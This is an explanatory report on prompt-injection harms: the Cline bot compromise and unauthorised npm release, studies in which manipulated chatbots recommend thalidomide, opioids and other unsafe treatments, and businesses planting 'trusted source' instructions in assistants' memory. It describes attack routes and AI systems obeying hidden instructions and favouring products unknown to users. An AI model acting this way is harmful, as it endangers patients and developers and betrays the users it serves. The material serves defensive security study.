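The bot was a confused deputy with more authority than its settings suggested. It could not change Cline's code and did not hold the credentials for publishing releases, but it shared temporary storage with the automated process that published Cline's nightly test versions. That process held credentials that also worked for ordinary releases, because the sites that distribute Cline tied them to the publisher or to the whole package.

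An attack would exploit trust at each step from the bot to developers' computers. The bot treated a stranger's text as a request, and the release process reused files that the bot could alter. npm, the public registry from which developers install JavaScript packages, accepted any version that came with a valid credential. Developers' computers then installed whatever npm listed as the latest version of Cline. Unlike ChatGPhish, the attack would not require anyone to believe what the bot wrote.

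### From Khan's report to the unauthorised release

Khan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 through GitHub's private reporting system and by email. Khan wrote again on 8 January, messaged Cline's chief executive on 18 January and sent a last email on 7 February. The only response was a ticket number. Khan published the findings on 9 February, and Cline removed the bot within 30 minutes, according to Cline's *Postmortem* (2026). The company later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

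Removing the bot did not undo any earlier theft. On 10 February someone emailed Khan anonymously, claiming to have working credentials for npm and for OpenVSX, one of two marketplaces that distribute Cline's extension for code editors. Khan forwarded the message to Cline, which replied the next day that it had replaced all its publishing credentials. It said it had also checked every release since 21 December and found nothing unauthorised, so users did not need to do anything.

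One stolen credential still worked because Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token (a string that acts as a password for publishing). They checked their work on a management page that listed no active tokens, but it did not show the exposed one.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, someone used that token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line tool. Cline's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026), says the program itself was identical to the previous release. The only change was an added instruction that made npm also install OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that runs on its user's computer and can have wide access to it. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and marked 2.3.0 as withdrawn seven minutes later, about eight hours after it appeared.

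The download figure comes from Likhith (2026), in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected*, written for the security company StepSecurity. It fits Cline's normal traffic, since Plate (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack targeting Cline installs OpenClaw*, counted 418,545 downloads in the 30 days up to 17 February, or about 4,650 in an average eight hours. Downloads don't measure how many people were affected, because an automated build system may fetch the same package many times a day and then discard the machine it ran on. The count therefore doesn't support the headline of grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Microsoft saw a "small but noticeable uptick" in OpenClaw installations that day, so the package did reach real machines, though nobody has published how many.

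### Who did it, and when

The best evidence about the intruder comes from Michael Bargury, a security researcher who used an AI tool to search a public archive of GitHub activity. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (Bargury, 2026) describes a deleted bug report he found there, with planted instructions in its title. An unknown account whose name imitated GitHub's own automation filed it on Cline's project on 28 January and closed it within five minutes. This was nearly four weeks after Khan's private report and 12 days before Khan went public.

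The planted text closely followed Khan's. Khan had tested the flaw on a public copy of the project, and Bargury concludes that the intruder probably found it by watching Khan's activity on GitHub. Khan confirmed that the copy had been public and denied owning the intruder's account. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* quotes Khan as saying that he tested on the copy, not on Cline's own repository.

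Bargury dates the theft of the credentials to the same night. The deleted report proves an attempt, but the nightly release process held the credentials, so an attacker could not have stolen them before its next run. Khan found unusual failures in that process between 31 January and 3 February, of a kind that a known tampering tool causes. The theft therefore most likely happened between 28 January and 9 February, the day Cline removed the bot.

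Even the attacker's route to the credentials is an inference, although a strong one. Cline's post-mortem explains how the bot could have led an attacker to them, but nobody has published a record of the theft. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says the exact method has not been publicly confirmed.

It is also uncertain whether one person did everything. Bargury attributes both the theft and the release to the same account with high confidence in the report, but had left open in working notes, published as *Claude Code transcript* (2026), whether a third person obtained and used the stolen token. The anonymous email doesn't settle this, because its sender has never been identified.

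Bargury thinks the intruder was probably a bug hunter giving a demonstration. The day before the attempt on Cline, the same account probed a test project that the software company New Relic set up for bug hunters. SafeDep also reads the release as a proof of concept, and Plate said it had "more the character of a prank than a serious attack". An attacker who wanted passwords could just as easily have made npm install a program to steal them.

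The publisher installed an AI agent on strangers' machines without asking them. The harmless package is good evidence of what the publisher was willing to do, but weaker evidence of why. By 17 February there was little left to demonstrate, since Khan had published the flaw and Cline had removed the bot. Khan had also demonstrated the flaw on a copy, without touching anyone else's computer.

### The harm done and the harm that was possible

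OpenClaw is not malware, and Cline reported no evidence that users' data had been exposed. But affected users received a powerful program they had not asked for. Regardless of who might be legally liable for the clean-up, users had to find out about the program, remove it and decide whether their computers were still safe.

Security companies disagreed about the danger. Likhith warned that OpenClaw installs itself as a background service that survives a restart, which could give an attacker lasting access. Plate, of Endor Labs, found that this release neither installed nor started the background service, and rated the impact as low. The release contained only an instruction to install the package, which supports Plate's view. A reader commented under LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) that OpenClaw does nothing useful until somebody connects it to a language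 model.

Users also received conflicting advice. Plate saw no need to replace passwords and keys, but Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) recommended replacing any the affected machine could reach. Snyk is a security partner of Cline, so it had no obvious reason to exaggerate.

The official advisory rates the incident's severity as "low", while Bargury says it is as high as possible. The advisory's rating fits what version 2.3.0 did to the people who installed it. Bargury was judging the access used to publish that version, which would have let the publisher send those people almost anything.

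The worst possibility was a malicious update to Cline's editor extension, which Cline had recently announced had five million installations. Khan pointed out that such an update would run on the computer of every developer who had automatic updates on. Editor extensions like Cline's run with all of their user's permissions and can often read source code and login keys. An attacker who stole the extension's credentials in late January could have used them until Cline replaced them between 9 and 11 February. Cline checked and found no sign that anyone had.

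By 17 February that danger had passed, because only the npm token still worked. At worst, the command-line tool could have stolen keys that morning from the machines that made those 4,000 downloads. That would still have been serious, because some of those machines build and publish software for other people.

Days later, an attacker used another project's stolen extension credentials to target developers. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) describes a campaign between 21 and 28 February in which an automated attacker broke into five of seven targeted projects, including Trivy, a widely used tool from Aqua Security. According to Pillar Security, the attacker stole Trivy's marketplace credentials and published a malicious editor extension that prompted developers' own AI assistants to collect the developers' login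 keys and send them out.

### Why ordinary caution would not have helped

Developers who installed or updated Cline from npm on the morning of 17 February also got OpenClaw, even though they were following the usual security advice to install software from the official source and keep it up to date. Version 2.3.0 was on Cline's real npm page and came from an account that belonged to Cline. Comparing the program with the previous version would have shown no difference, and a scan for known malware would have found none. npm runs a package's installation instructions automatically, so OpenClaw was installed before the developer opened Cline.

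Users also had no practical way to judge the initial weakness. The bot's settings were in a public file, but few people read a project's automation files before installing its software. Anyone who did would also have needed to know about the shared storage and what the nightly credentials allowed.

One visible warning sign was that version 2.3.0 lacked a provenance attestation, a cryptographic record of the project and build process that a package came from. Cline's earlier releases had included one. StepSecurity's monitoring system detected the missing record and other irregularities 14 minutes after publication, but npm still installed the package because it does not require the record. Plate thinks developers could reasonably check the few packages they choose themselves, but not the hundreds or thousands that those packages bring in. For those dependencies, Plate argues, npm would have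 to let users refuse a version whose record has suddenly disappeared.

Stricter precautions than usual could have worked. StepSecurity sells a check that holds back new package versions for two days by default, longer than the eight hours this release was available. But the same delay holds back urgent security fixes, including Cline's own clean version. The check also relies on somebody else installing or inspecting the package first.

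On 9 February, Khan had warned users to turn off the extension's automatic updates and not to update the command-line tool until Cline had dealt with the risk. Anyone who followed this advice would have had to decide when the risk was over, and two days later Cline mistakenly said that it was.

### What each repair cut off

Cline's repairs act at different points in the chain, and several of them could not undo what had already happened further along.

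| Repair | Date | Link it cuts | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed the bot | 9 February | Strangers' text no longer reaches an assistant that can run commands | Credentials already stolen |
| Stopped the release process from reusing stored files | 9 February | A hijacked bot can no longer tamper with releases through shared storage | Credentials already stolen |
| Replaced the editor extension's credentials | 9 to 11 February | Stolen copies can no longer publish an extension | The npm token |
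| Revoked the npm token | 17 February | The stolen token can no longer publish a package | Copies of 2.3.0 already installed |
| Published version 2.4.0 | 17 February | New installations receive a clean program | OpenClaw, until each user removes it |
| Moved npm publishing to short-lived credentials | After the release | Leaves no lasting npm token to steal | Tampering inside the release process itself |

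Under the new publishing method, the automated release process receives a credential that soon expires, so a copy stolen in January would be useless in February. grith writes that this change alone would have prevented the attack. That is true of the release on 17 February, but a short-lived credential does not keep a hijacked bot away from the release process, so Cline still needed the first two repairs.

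Likhith found that Cline's earlier releases already used short-lived credentials, and Plate concluded from npm's records that Cline had left the old method enabled too. npm's documentation recommends restricting the old method once the new one works.

The failed replacement of the npm token was a human mistake that didn't involve the AI bot. Deleting the wrong token produces no visible sign of the error, and Cline had checked the page where it expected to see the right answer. In its post-mortem, as grith summarises it, Cline promises stricter checks when replacing credentials, a formal process with deadlines for handling security reports, and outside audits of the release system. The deadlines may matter most, because if Cline had acted on Khan's report within three weeks, it would have removed the bot before the stranger's bug report arrived.

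GitHub, which runs npm, later restricted some long-lived tokens. According to GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026), tokens that skip the second login step can no longer create further tokens or change who maintains a package. This makes it harder for a thief to take over an account with a stolen token. The restrictions do not cover publishing a release, which is what the intruder did with Cline.

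### Similar bots on other projects

Cline was not unusual in giving a bot too much access. *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) examined 13,392 automated AI workflows in 10,792 projects. The researchers' detection tool flagged 519 possible weaknesses, and they confirmed that an attacker could exploit 496 of them under the conditions they assumed, or roughly one for every 27 workflows. The study doesn't show that anybody attacked these projects, or that each weakness exposed something as valuable as Cline's publishing credentials.

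However, Microsoft (2026) found that attackers had planted instructions in public projects that used AI bots from several vendors. In one case, a bot followed a false feature request and proposed a change to a documentation website. If someone had accepted the change, the site could have stolen the login sessions of its visitors, who had no connection with the bot. Microsoft believes the attacker was practising on a copy of the real project.

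Microsoft also found a flaw in the same Anthropic software that Cline had used. Anthropic had shielded secret keys from one of Claude's tools but not from another, so planted text could lead Claude to reveal a key. Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it on 5 May. SC Media reported that researchers at Novee Security had found coding tools from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI vulnerable to malicious instructions in public bug reports, and that a flaw in Google's tool received the highest possible severity score.

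AI bots sometimes refuse hostile instructions. In the February campaign that hit Trivy, the attacker replaced one project's instructions for its AI code reviewer with hostile ones. Pillar Security says the reviewer, Claude, detected and refused them within 82 seconds. The attacker's successes elsewhere came mostly through older weaknesses in automated workflows that involved no AI bot. Most hidden text addressed to AI on GitHub isn't hostile. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) found that it comes mainly from projects directing their own agents.

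A project that runs such a bot cannot count on it to refuse malicious instructions every time. Microsoft advises owners never to let one workflow combine reading untrusted text, access to secrets, and the ability to make changes or send data out. Cline's bot combined all three, though the only secret it held directly was a key for using Claude. Owners applying the rule also have to consider whatever the bot can reach through other systems. Cline's publishing credentials were outside the bot's own settings but only one step away.

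## Medical advice from manipulated chatbots

A manipulated chatbot can harm someone by recommending a drug that is dangerous for them. Lee, Jun and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice*, using simulated conversations between patients and commercial models. The models gave unsafe advice in 102 of the 108 manipulated conversations (94.4%).

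### How the study worked

The study, published in the medical journal JAMA Network Open, used 12 clinical scenarios, each with an attacker who wanted the model to recommend a particular unsuitable treatment. Five scenarios promoted red ginseng, a herbal product, for conditions such as diabetes and cancer. Four promoted oxycodone, a strong opioid, for complaints such as a cough or toothache. The other three promoted thalidomide for nausea in pregnancy, methotrexate with ginseng in pregnancy, and the opioid meperidine for someone taking an antidepressant that reacts dangerously with it. Thalidomide and methotrexate can both cause severe birth defects.

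Every conversation had six turns. The patient asked for a treatment in the third, the model made its main recommendation in the fourth, the patient asked about safety in the fifth, and the model gave follow-up advice in the sixth. In the manipulated conversations, a program added hidden instructions to the patient's request for treatment. In the milder scenarios, the instructions used the patient's details to make the treatment seem suitable, while in the most dangerous ones they cited invented studies or guidelines.

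The researchers tested three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku. They ran each model through each scenario three times with the manipulation and three times without, for a total of 216 conversations.

Five clinicians who co-wrote the paper agreed on a harm level for each scenario. They considered how serious the consequences could be, whether they were reversible and what regulators had said about the treatment. The level does not depend on what a model wrote, so a hesitant recommendation of thalidomide counts the same as a confident one.

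### Which models gave the advice, and for how long

GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite gave the unsafe recommendation in all 36 of their manipulated conversations, and Claude 3 Haiku did so in 30 of 36. Haiku refused to recommend thalidomide all three times and resisted recommending oxycodone in three of its six conversations about coughs and flu. But the paper's totals imply that it recommended methotrexate to a pregnant patient every time. Its thalidomide refusals therefore seem more specific to that notorious drug than a sign of general caution about pregnancy, and Lee and colleagues suggest that a keyword filter may partly explain them.

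The models rarely gave this advice without the manipulation. The paper reports four such errors in 108 ordinary conversations, although its breakdown by type of scenario accounts for only one.

After the patient asked about safety, the unsafe advice persisted in 75 of the 108 manipulated conversations: 31 of 36 with Gemini, 30 of 36 with GPT-4o-mini and 14 of 36 with Haiku. Asan Medical Center's *Most Commercial AI Systems Compromised by Malicious Attacks* (2026), a press release from one of the hospitals involved, says persistence exceeded 80% in all three models, but Haiku's rate was 38.9%.

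Persistence also depended on the treatment. The models still recommended ginseng in 41 of 45 conversations and opioids in 18 of 36. The opioid figure overstates the attacker's influence, because the models also gave mildly inappropriate opioid advice at that stage in 10 of 36 ordinary conversations.

### An apparent mix-up in the harm levels

The abstract gives a success rate of 91.7% (33 of 36 conversations) for the extremely high-harm scenarios. But the paper lists five scenarios at that level, which would make 45 conversations with three models and three runs each. It lists four scenarios at the high-harm level, which would make 36 conversations, but reports 45.

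The paper appears to have swapped the labels "high" and "extremely high" on two of its results. Only six manipulated conversations failed to produce the unsafe advice, all of them with Haiku. Three concerned thalidomide, which the clinicians had graded extremely high, and three concerned oxycodone for a cough or flu, which they had graded high. Subtracting three from the correct total for each grade gives the two fractions the paper reports, but with the labels reversed.

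| Harm level | Scenarios | Unsafe advice, as reported | Unsafe advice, recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 3 | 27 of 27 (100%) | 27 of 27 (100%) |
| High | 4 | 42 of 45 (93.3%) | 33 of 36 (91.7%) |
| Extremely high | 5 | 33 of 36 (91.7%) | 42 of 45 (93.3%) |

The correction makes little difference to the result. A more important limit is that the grading covers how much a treatment would harm someone who took it, but not how easily they could get it. Thalidomide, methotrexate and the opioids normally require a prescription, so a doctor and a pharmacist would each have a chance to object, but anyone can buy red ginseng in a shop. Patients may therefore be more likely to follow the advice that the clinicians graded as less harmful. For example, someone with diabetes might take ginseng and put off proper treatment.

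### The follow-up on larger models

In October 2025 the researchers tried the thalidomide scenario on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, with five manipulated and five ordinary runs per model. GPT-5 and Gemini recommended thalidomide in all five manipulated runs. Claude recommended it in four, and in the fifth began to use the planted material and then corrected itself. No model recommended it in an ordinary run.

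The results show that leading models of late 2025 could recommend thalidomide, one of the best-known dangers in pregnancy, to a pregnant patient. But the test was small and covered only one scenario, and newer models have since replaced all three that were tested. Five runs are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. An attack that works three times in four would still succeed in all five runs in nearly a quarter of such tests. Haiku had refused to recommend thalidomide, but the researchers refined the attack and moved it to the start of the conversation before testing Sonnet, so the results don't show that Sonnet was easier to manipulate.

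### Where the manipulation entered

Lee and colleagues changed the patient's message on its way to the model, as an attacker could do with, for example, a malicious browser extension. In ChatGPhish and Morris II, the attacker only had to leave text where an assistant would read it. Lee and colleagues mention web searches and medical records as other possible routes but did not test them, so their 94.4% success rate is not an estimate of how often a planted web page would work.

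How much a better model would help also depends on the route of attack. A browser extension that can rewrite a patient's question can often rewrite the answer on the screen too, and then even a model that resists manipulation would not protect the patient.

In *MPIB*, Lee, Jang and Choi (2026) tested 13 open models with the attacker's text placed either in the user's message or in a document the model retrieved. They graded answers from 0 to 4 for the clinical harm they could cause, and counted 3 or above as severe. With Qwen-2.5-72B, 65.7% of answers were severely harmful when the text was in the user's message, compared with 7.8% when it was in a retrieved document. All 13 models gave severely harmful answers more often when the text was in the user's message. Even so, with every model, planted documents led to answers that could cause at least moderate harm in more than half of cases.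 Models with extra medical training did worse than most of the general ones.

The attack route may not explain the whole gap, because the attacks in messages used exam cases while those in documents used questions about research evidence. An AI judge graded the answers, and the researchers counted its unreadable ratings, more than a quarter of the total, as harmful. Two clinicians who graded 300 answers agreed with each other in 97.3% of cases on whether the harm was severe, but that does not show how closely the AI judge would match them.

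The same pattern appears in newer models. In *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that suggest diagnoses, plan treatment and prepare medical bills in a simulated health service. Attacks through the user's message succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 60.9% of cases, and attacks through tools, records and other material succeeded in 36.9%. Against the earlier GPT-5.2, the rates were 70.3% and 46.9%. GPT-5.4 was much better than GPT-5.2 at the ordinary medical tasks but only somewhat harder to manipulate.

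Models also give weight to user messages that nobody has tampered with. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) found that GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash sometimes repeated a harmful next step that a clinician had suggested. They did so much less often when the prompt said that the clinician was inexperienced or unsure. GPT-5, for instance, went from consistently repeating 35.6% of the mildly harmful suggestions to 6.8%.

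Text inside medical images can mislead models too. In *Prompt injection attacks on vision language models in oncology*, Clusmann, Ferber and colleagues (2025) placed instructions either in images from 18 patients with confirmed cancers or in the accompanying prompt. GPT-4o missed 22% of the lesions without an attack and 89% with one. Faint or tiny text, which a person would easily overlook, worked about as well on GPT-4o as large, clear text. *Prompt injection attacks on vision-language models for surgical decision support* reports that planted text could also make models miss polyps during colonoscopies.

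### Whether anyone would follow the advice

Lee and colleagues' study included no patients and did not measure whether readers would believe the advice or act on it. A pregnant woman might recognise the name thalidomide, or ask her doctor before taking it. The nearest evidence on belief comes from a randomised trial of 44 physicians, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Average diagnostic accuracy was 73.3% among physicians whose ChatGPT advice contained deliberate errors and 84.9% among the rest.

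In *What the model knows but does not say*, Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues (2026) tested whether doctors could spot manipulation by reading a model's answers. They planted instructions in hospital discharge letters and medical images, either to leave out the patient's diagnoses or to favour a particular blood-pressure drug. Two physicians then read 234 answers from manipulated and ordinary runs without knowing which were which.

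The physicians flagged almost none of the answers with missing diagnoses, which read as pleasant, reassuring summaries. But when the planted text was in an image and promoted the drug, they flagged 87% of answers in one version of the attack and 74% in the other. Many answers in the first version cited a supposed prescribing note from the hospital, which made the manipulation easier to spot.

The physicians saw only the answers, not the letters or images behind them. A doctor who already knew about a patient's kidney tumour would probably notice that it was missing from the summary. But people often ask for a summary because they haven't read the original, and a patient or a doctor at another hospital might have nothing to compare it with.

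### Why security software has little to scan

Browsers can check links against a list of fraudulent sites, and scanners can check programs against known malware, but neither method works on a sentence recommending methotrexate. That recommendation may be good advice for someone with arthritis and dangerous advice for someone who is pregnant. To tell which, software would have to know about the patient and understand enough medicine to judge the recommendation.

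*Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) recommends four layers of protection for health systems. The software checks who is using the model, screens incoming text for known attacks and verifies that the model has permission for any action it tries to take in another system. A person must then approve major actions, such as changing a patient's record. These precautions are sensible for an agent that can act, but the last two layers would not examine written advice to a patient at home.

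Screening the incoming text is also difficult when it reads like ordinary medical writing. In *The Model Knows Better*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) added misleading passages to patient records and gave them to teams of models that discuss a case before answering. Even with the best existing defence, a note claiming the support of an expert team changed the answer in 31% of cases with one model and 44% with another. The note contained no command for a filter to detect. Discussion among the models did not reliably help, because they had all read the same note.

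Checking the medical content worked better than searching for an attack. A model that had followed a planted passage rejected it in 84% to 89% of cases when the researchers separately asked it to compare the passage with the patient's symptoms and test results. They used this check to build a defence that removes unsupported judgments from the record before the system decides again. On exam questions, the defence cut the attacker's success rate from 22–61% to 4–7%, but on the free-text cases from *MPIB*, 12% to 20% of answers were still harmful. The method also needs true findings to check against, and a public chatbot usually has only what the patient typed.

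Text that falsely claims authority can mislead many models. *Measuring Epistemic Resilience of LLMs Under Misleading Medical Context* (2026) tested 11 model configurations and found that their average accuracy on medical questions fell from 71.1% to 38.0% when misleading text accompanied the question. Invented rules written in formal language misled the models most. Fourteen clinicians from seven countries reviewed the material and found that many of the misled answers could cause serious harm.

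Some manipulated advice is hard even for someone with medical knowledge to catch, because each choice is defensible by itself. In Chen and colleagues' tests, attacks through tools and records got GPT-5.4 to choose an unnecessarily expensive drug in 86.2% of attempts and an expensive test in 84.6%. Attempts to make agents order an obviously unreasonable number of tests failed completely with most models.

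A bad answer does not prove that a chatbot was attacked. In *HealthCraft* (2026), a simulation of emergency medicine, Claude Opus 4.6 failed at least one safety requirement in 27.5% of trials and GPT-5.4 in 34.0%. A hospital that investigated every dangerous answer as a possible attack would spend much of its time on ordinary mistakes.

Hauke and colleagues instead looked for signs in the model's internal activity, using a second model to translate it into plain language and an AI judge to read the translation. This exposed at least 90% of the omissions in Gemma-3-27B's summaries of discharge letters. But in the most effective drug attack, all 50 answers recommended the attacker's drug and the judge flagged only seven. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which a hospital that rents a commercial chatbot usually doesn't have.

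Bad advice is also harder to withdraw than a bad link. When a hosting company takes down a fraudulent page, every link to it stops working, including those nobody has found. A chatbot's owner, like the oven retailer, would have to contact each person who received the advice. If the attacker had altered messages in the patient's browser, as in Lee and colleagues' follow-up, the planted text would appear in the owner's records as the patient's own.

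## Companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memory

In the medical tests, planted text affected only the conversation it appeared in. Many assistants keep notes between conversations, and a planted instruction that gets into those notes can keep affecting later conversations. In February 2026 Microsoft reported that ordinary businesses were trying to get themselves listed as trusted sources in assistants' notes, a practice it called AI Recommendation Poisoning.

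### What Microsoft found

Some websites place a "Summarize with AI" button beside their articles. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant, such as Copilot or ChatGPT, with a prompt already filled in. In the cases Microsoft collected, the prompt contained a request for a summary and an instruction to remember the company, usually as a trusted source on its subject.

Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic. They found about 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, including a security company, in more than a dozen industries such as finance, health, law and recipes. The most aggressive prompts would have stored a whole sales pitch. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools that add such buttons to a website. Their makers advertise them as a form of search engine optimisation (SEO), which means getting a site noticed by search engines.

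The company's instruction appears in the user's own input box, as if the user had typed it, whereas in ChatGPhish the instruction was part of the page. Microsoft lists separating user instructions from outside content among its defences, but this may do little here because the company's text is already part of the user's input.

### How one click can affect later conversations

An assistant's memory is a set of notes that the surrounding software stores and shows to the language model in later conversations, because the model itself retains nothing between them. The notes may record the user's writing preferences, current work, or standing instructions such as always citing sources.

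Seo, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *MEMORY Wins All* that personal agents receive their stored notes with every later request. They found that opinions planted in those notes tilted later answers. A note saved while someone reads an article on invoicing could therefore affect the answer they get when they ask about accounting software a month later. By then the article is closed, and nothing in the new conversation looks suspicious.

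Users seldom write these notes themselves. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes a Google tool that moves a person's stored memories from other assistants into Gemini. In Google's demonstration, the imported text was a profile that software had assembled from passing remarks in months of chats. The tool could presumably also move an entry that a company had planted.

However, getting an assistant to store a note is easier than changing its answers. In an experiment in *Remembered as Brief* (2026), during a chat about something unrelated, such as organising a garage, a user made a passing remark that suggested anxiety about numbers. Five models then wrote notes on the chat, and 78% to 100% of the notes recorded the remark as a trait. Only DeepSeek clearly acted on it later, leaving out important information about 8 percentage points more often than after the same chat without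 the remark. An explicit instruction to favour a company might have a stronger effect than a vague trait, but the experiment didn't test that.

Planted text can also reach an assistant's memory without the user clicking a button. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes an analysis by the security firm Forcepoint in which an agent stores hidden text from a web page as a "fact" and relies on it weeks later in unrelated tasks.

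### What Microsoft did not show

Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked the links, how many assistants stored the instruction, or whether anyone received a different recommendation as a result. It illustrated the storage step with an invented website, which an assistant saved to its memory as a trusted source.

The effect varied between assistants and changed over time as their makers added protections. In several cases, Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported earlier.

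The severe consequences in Microsoft's text are hypothetical. In one example, a finance chief commits millions to Relecloud, a fictional cloud provider. In others, a business owner puts the company's reserves into cryptocurrency and a parent hears nothing about the dangers of an online game.

Retellings can easily leave out these limits. The OECD's *Microsoft Warns of Widespread AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks*, an entry in a public database of AI incidents, treats the attempts as evidence that harm has already happened. Its AI-generated summary also puts the number of companies at over 50, although Microsoft had found about 50 prompts from 31 companies.

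### What hidden instructions on the web are for

Microsoft looked only at links in email. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) looked at the open web, searching 1.2 billion addresses from an October 2025 web archive for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection. They checked the matches and found instructions to AI systems on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Adding results from two search services for internet-connected machines brought the total to 15,387 instances on 2,042 hosts (roughly, websites).

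| Apparent aim | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Stop AI systems from reusing personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Reveal whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Steal data | 13 | 10 |

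Some instances count towards more than one aim. Most of the instructions look like attempts by website owners to prevent or spoil automated copying of their pages. Promotion accounts for about a tenth, including 502 demands for positive reviews and 48 attempts to make the AI favour a job candidate. Another 542 instances are demands that the AI cite a particular source, but nearly all of them came from one website, so the number of hosts is a better guide to how common the practice is.

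The total is a lower bound because the search covered only known phrases, mostly in English. It also probably missed requests like those Microsoft found. In 99% of the confirmed instances, the text instructed the model to abandon its task, whereas the companies' buttons sent a request for a real summary with another instruction added.

Khodayari and colleagues tried 100 of the instructions on 13 models that were summarising pages. Small models followed the instructions in 4.2% of runs and commercial models in 0.6%. Each test covered a single summary and did not involve memory.

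Google scanned several versions of the same archive and reported in April 2026 that it had also found mostly pranks, promotion and attempts to keep AI systems away. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google did not say how many there were. The attempts it found were mostly unsophisticated.

### The same claim from criminals and from real businesses

Criminals also tell assistants which source to trust. In July 2026, Zscaler reported on a fake copy of DeBank, a service for tracking cryptocurrency holdings. Hidden text on the site described it as the authoritative DeBank address and included instructions for AI systems to rank it first.

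Zscaler tested 26 models on the fake site, and two judged it genuine. GPT-5.4 made this mistake when it had other web pages to compare but not the official address, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 made it when it saw only the fake site. No model made it when it also had the official site. In Zscaler's other case, a fake software documentation page required a $3 payment for a licence key, and four of the 26 models paid. Zscaler calls these results evidence of real-world impact, but it ran the tests on its own agent with no real money.

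No single fact exposes an assistant's bias towards a genuine payroll company the way DeBank's real address exposes the fake site. All 31 companies Microsoft found were real businesses, and recommending any of them could be defensible in a single answer. The harm builds up over many answers, as the assistant keeps recommending one company and leaves out its rivals without the user knowing why.

That pattern is hard to distinguish from ordinary chatbot advice. For *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,536 answers to real shopping questions. ChatGPT stated a personal preference in 79% of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini, and the recommended products often changed when the researchers repeated a question. So neither a strong preference for one brand nor a colleague getting a different answer is a sign of tampering.

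### Where marketing ends and hijacking begins

Companies are entitled to try to persuade people, and an assistant that reads their pages will encounter that persuasion too. A page might advertise expert endorsements and a sale that ends tonight. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) found that such claims, with no hidden command, made models less reliable at choosing products. The claims may be unfair or even false, but they are still marketing, because the company makes them to every reader and the assistant is still doing the task its user set.

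Text addressed directly to AI readers is harder to judge. Google found a site whose author told AI systems to add useful context to any summary, and classed it as benign. *Fooling AI Agents*, a March 2026 report by Unit 42 at the security company Palo Alto Networks, opens with a visible notice telling AI agents not to follow the malicious examples it discusses. Most users would welcome both instructions. They would object to an instruction to leave out bad reviews or distrust every other source, because the assistant would then serve the publisher while appearing to serve them.

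Whether the text is hidden helps to tell the two apart, but not conclusively. Khodayari and colleagues found that visitors could not see about 87% of the instances. Many of those were requests not to copy a page, placed where only software would look, much like the notices website owners have long left for search engines. Developers' rules for models give neither kind of embedded instruction any authority, but a model can still use a helpful notice as information.

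The stored instruction is the clearest case of hijacking because the user asks for a summary of one article and the company gains an advantage in unrelated conversations. The button offers only a summary, which weakens the company's possible defense that the user pressed it and might have read the request in the input box. If the button also said that it would add the company to the assistant's memory, pressing it would be more like signing up for a newsletter, which few people would call hijacking.

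Planted recommendations also hurt honest competitors, who don't rely on the assistant's output themselves. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication for marketers, notes that companies working legitimately on how they appear in AI answers now compete with others that may be planting recommendations. It quotes a Google executive who explains that AI search finds businesses to recommend by checking what other sites say about them. Companies that plant recommendations in an assistant's memory avoid that check.

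### Agents that make suggestions unprompted

Some agents offer suggestions before anyone asks, which gives a biased agent more chances to influence its user. Wang and colleagues used such agents in the seller experiments described earlier. The agents had their users' notes and preferences, so they could find personal reasons for buying that the seller could not know.

In one setting, with GPT-5 as both agent and simulated user, the user accepted the product in 11.8% of cases when the product's content was neutral. Acceptance rose to 43.8% when the content included an instruction to favour the product, and to 79.9% when it also included an instruction to connect the product to the user's needs. In a follow-up test, making proposals longer did little to raise acceptance, and the simulated users rejected every proposal that named the wrong configuration. The influence thus depended on the agent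 giving true reasons that suited the user, so checking its statements one by one would not reveal the bias.

Even with the planted text, the seller's product sold less often when it was worse or more expensive than its rivals.

The researchers also tried 25 longer conversations in which an organisation wanted something other than a sale, such as attendance at an event or a regular commitment. Final approval rose from two cases to six, but the sample was small and the users were again simulated.

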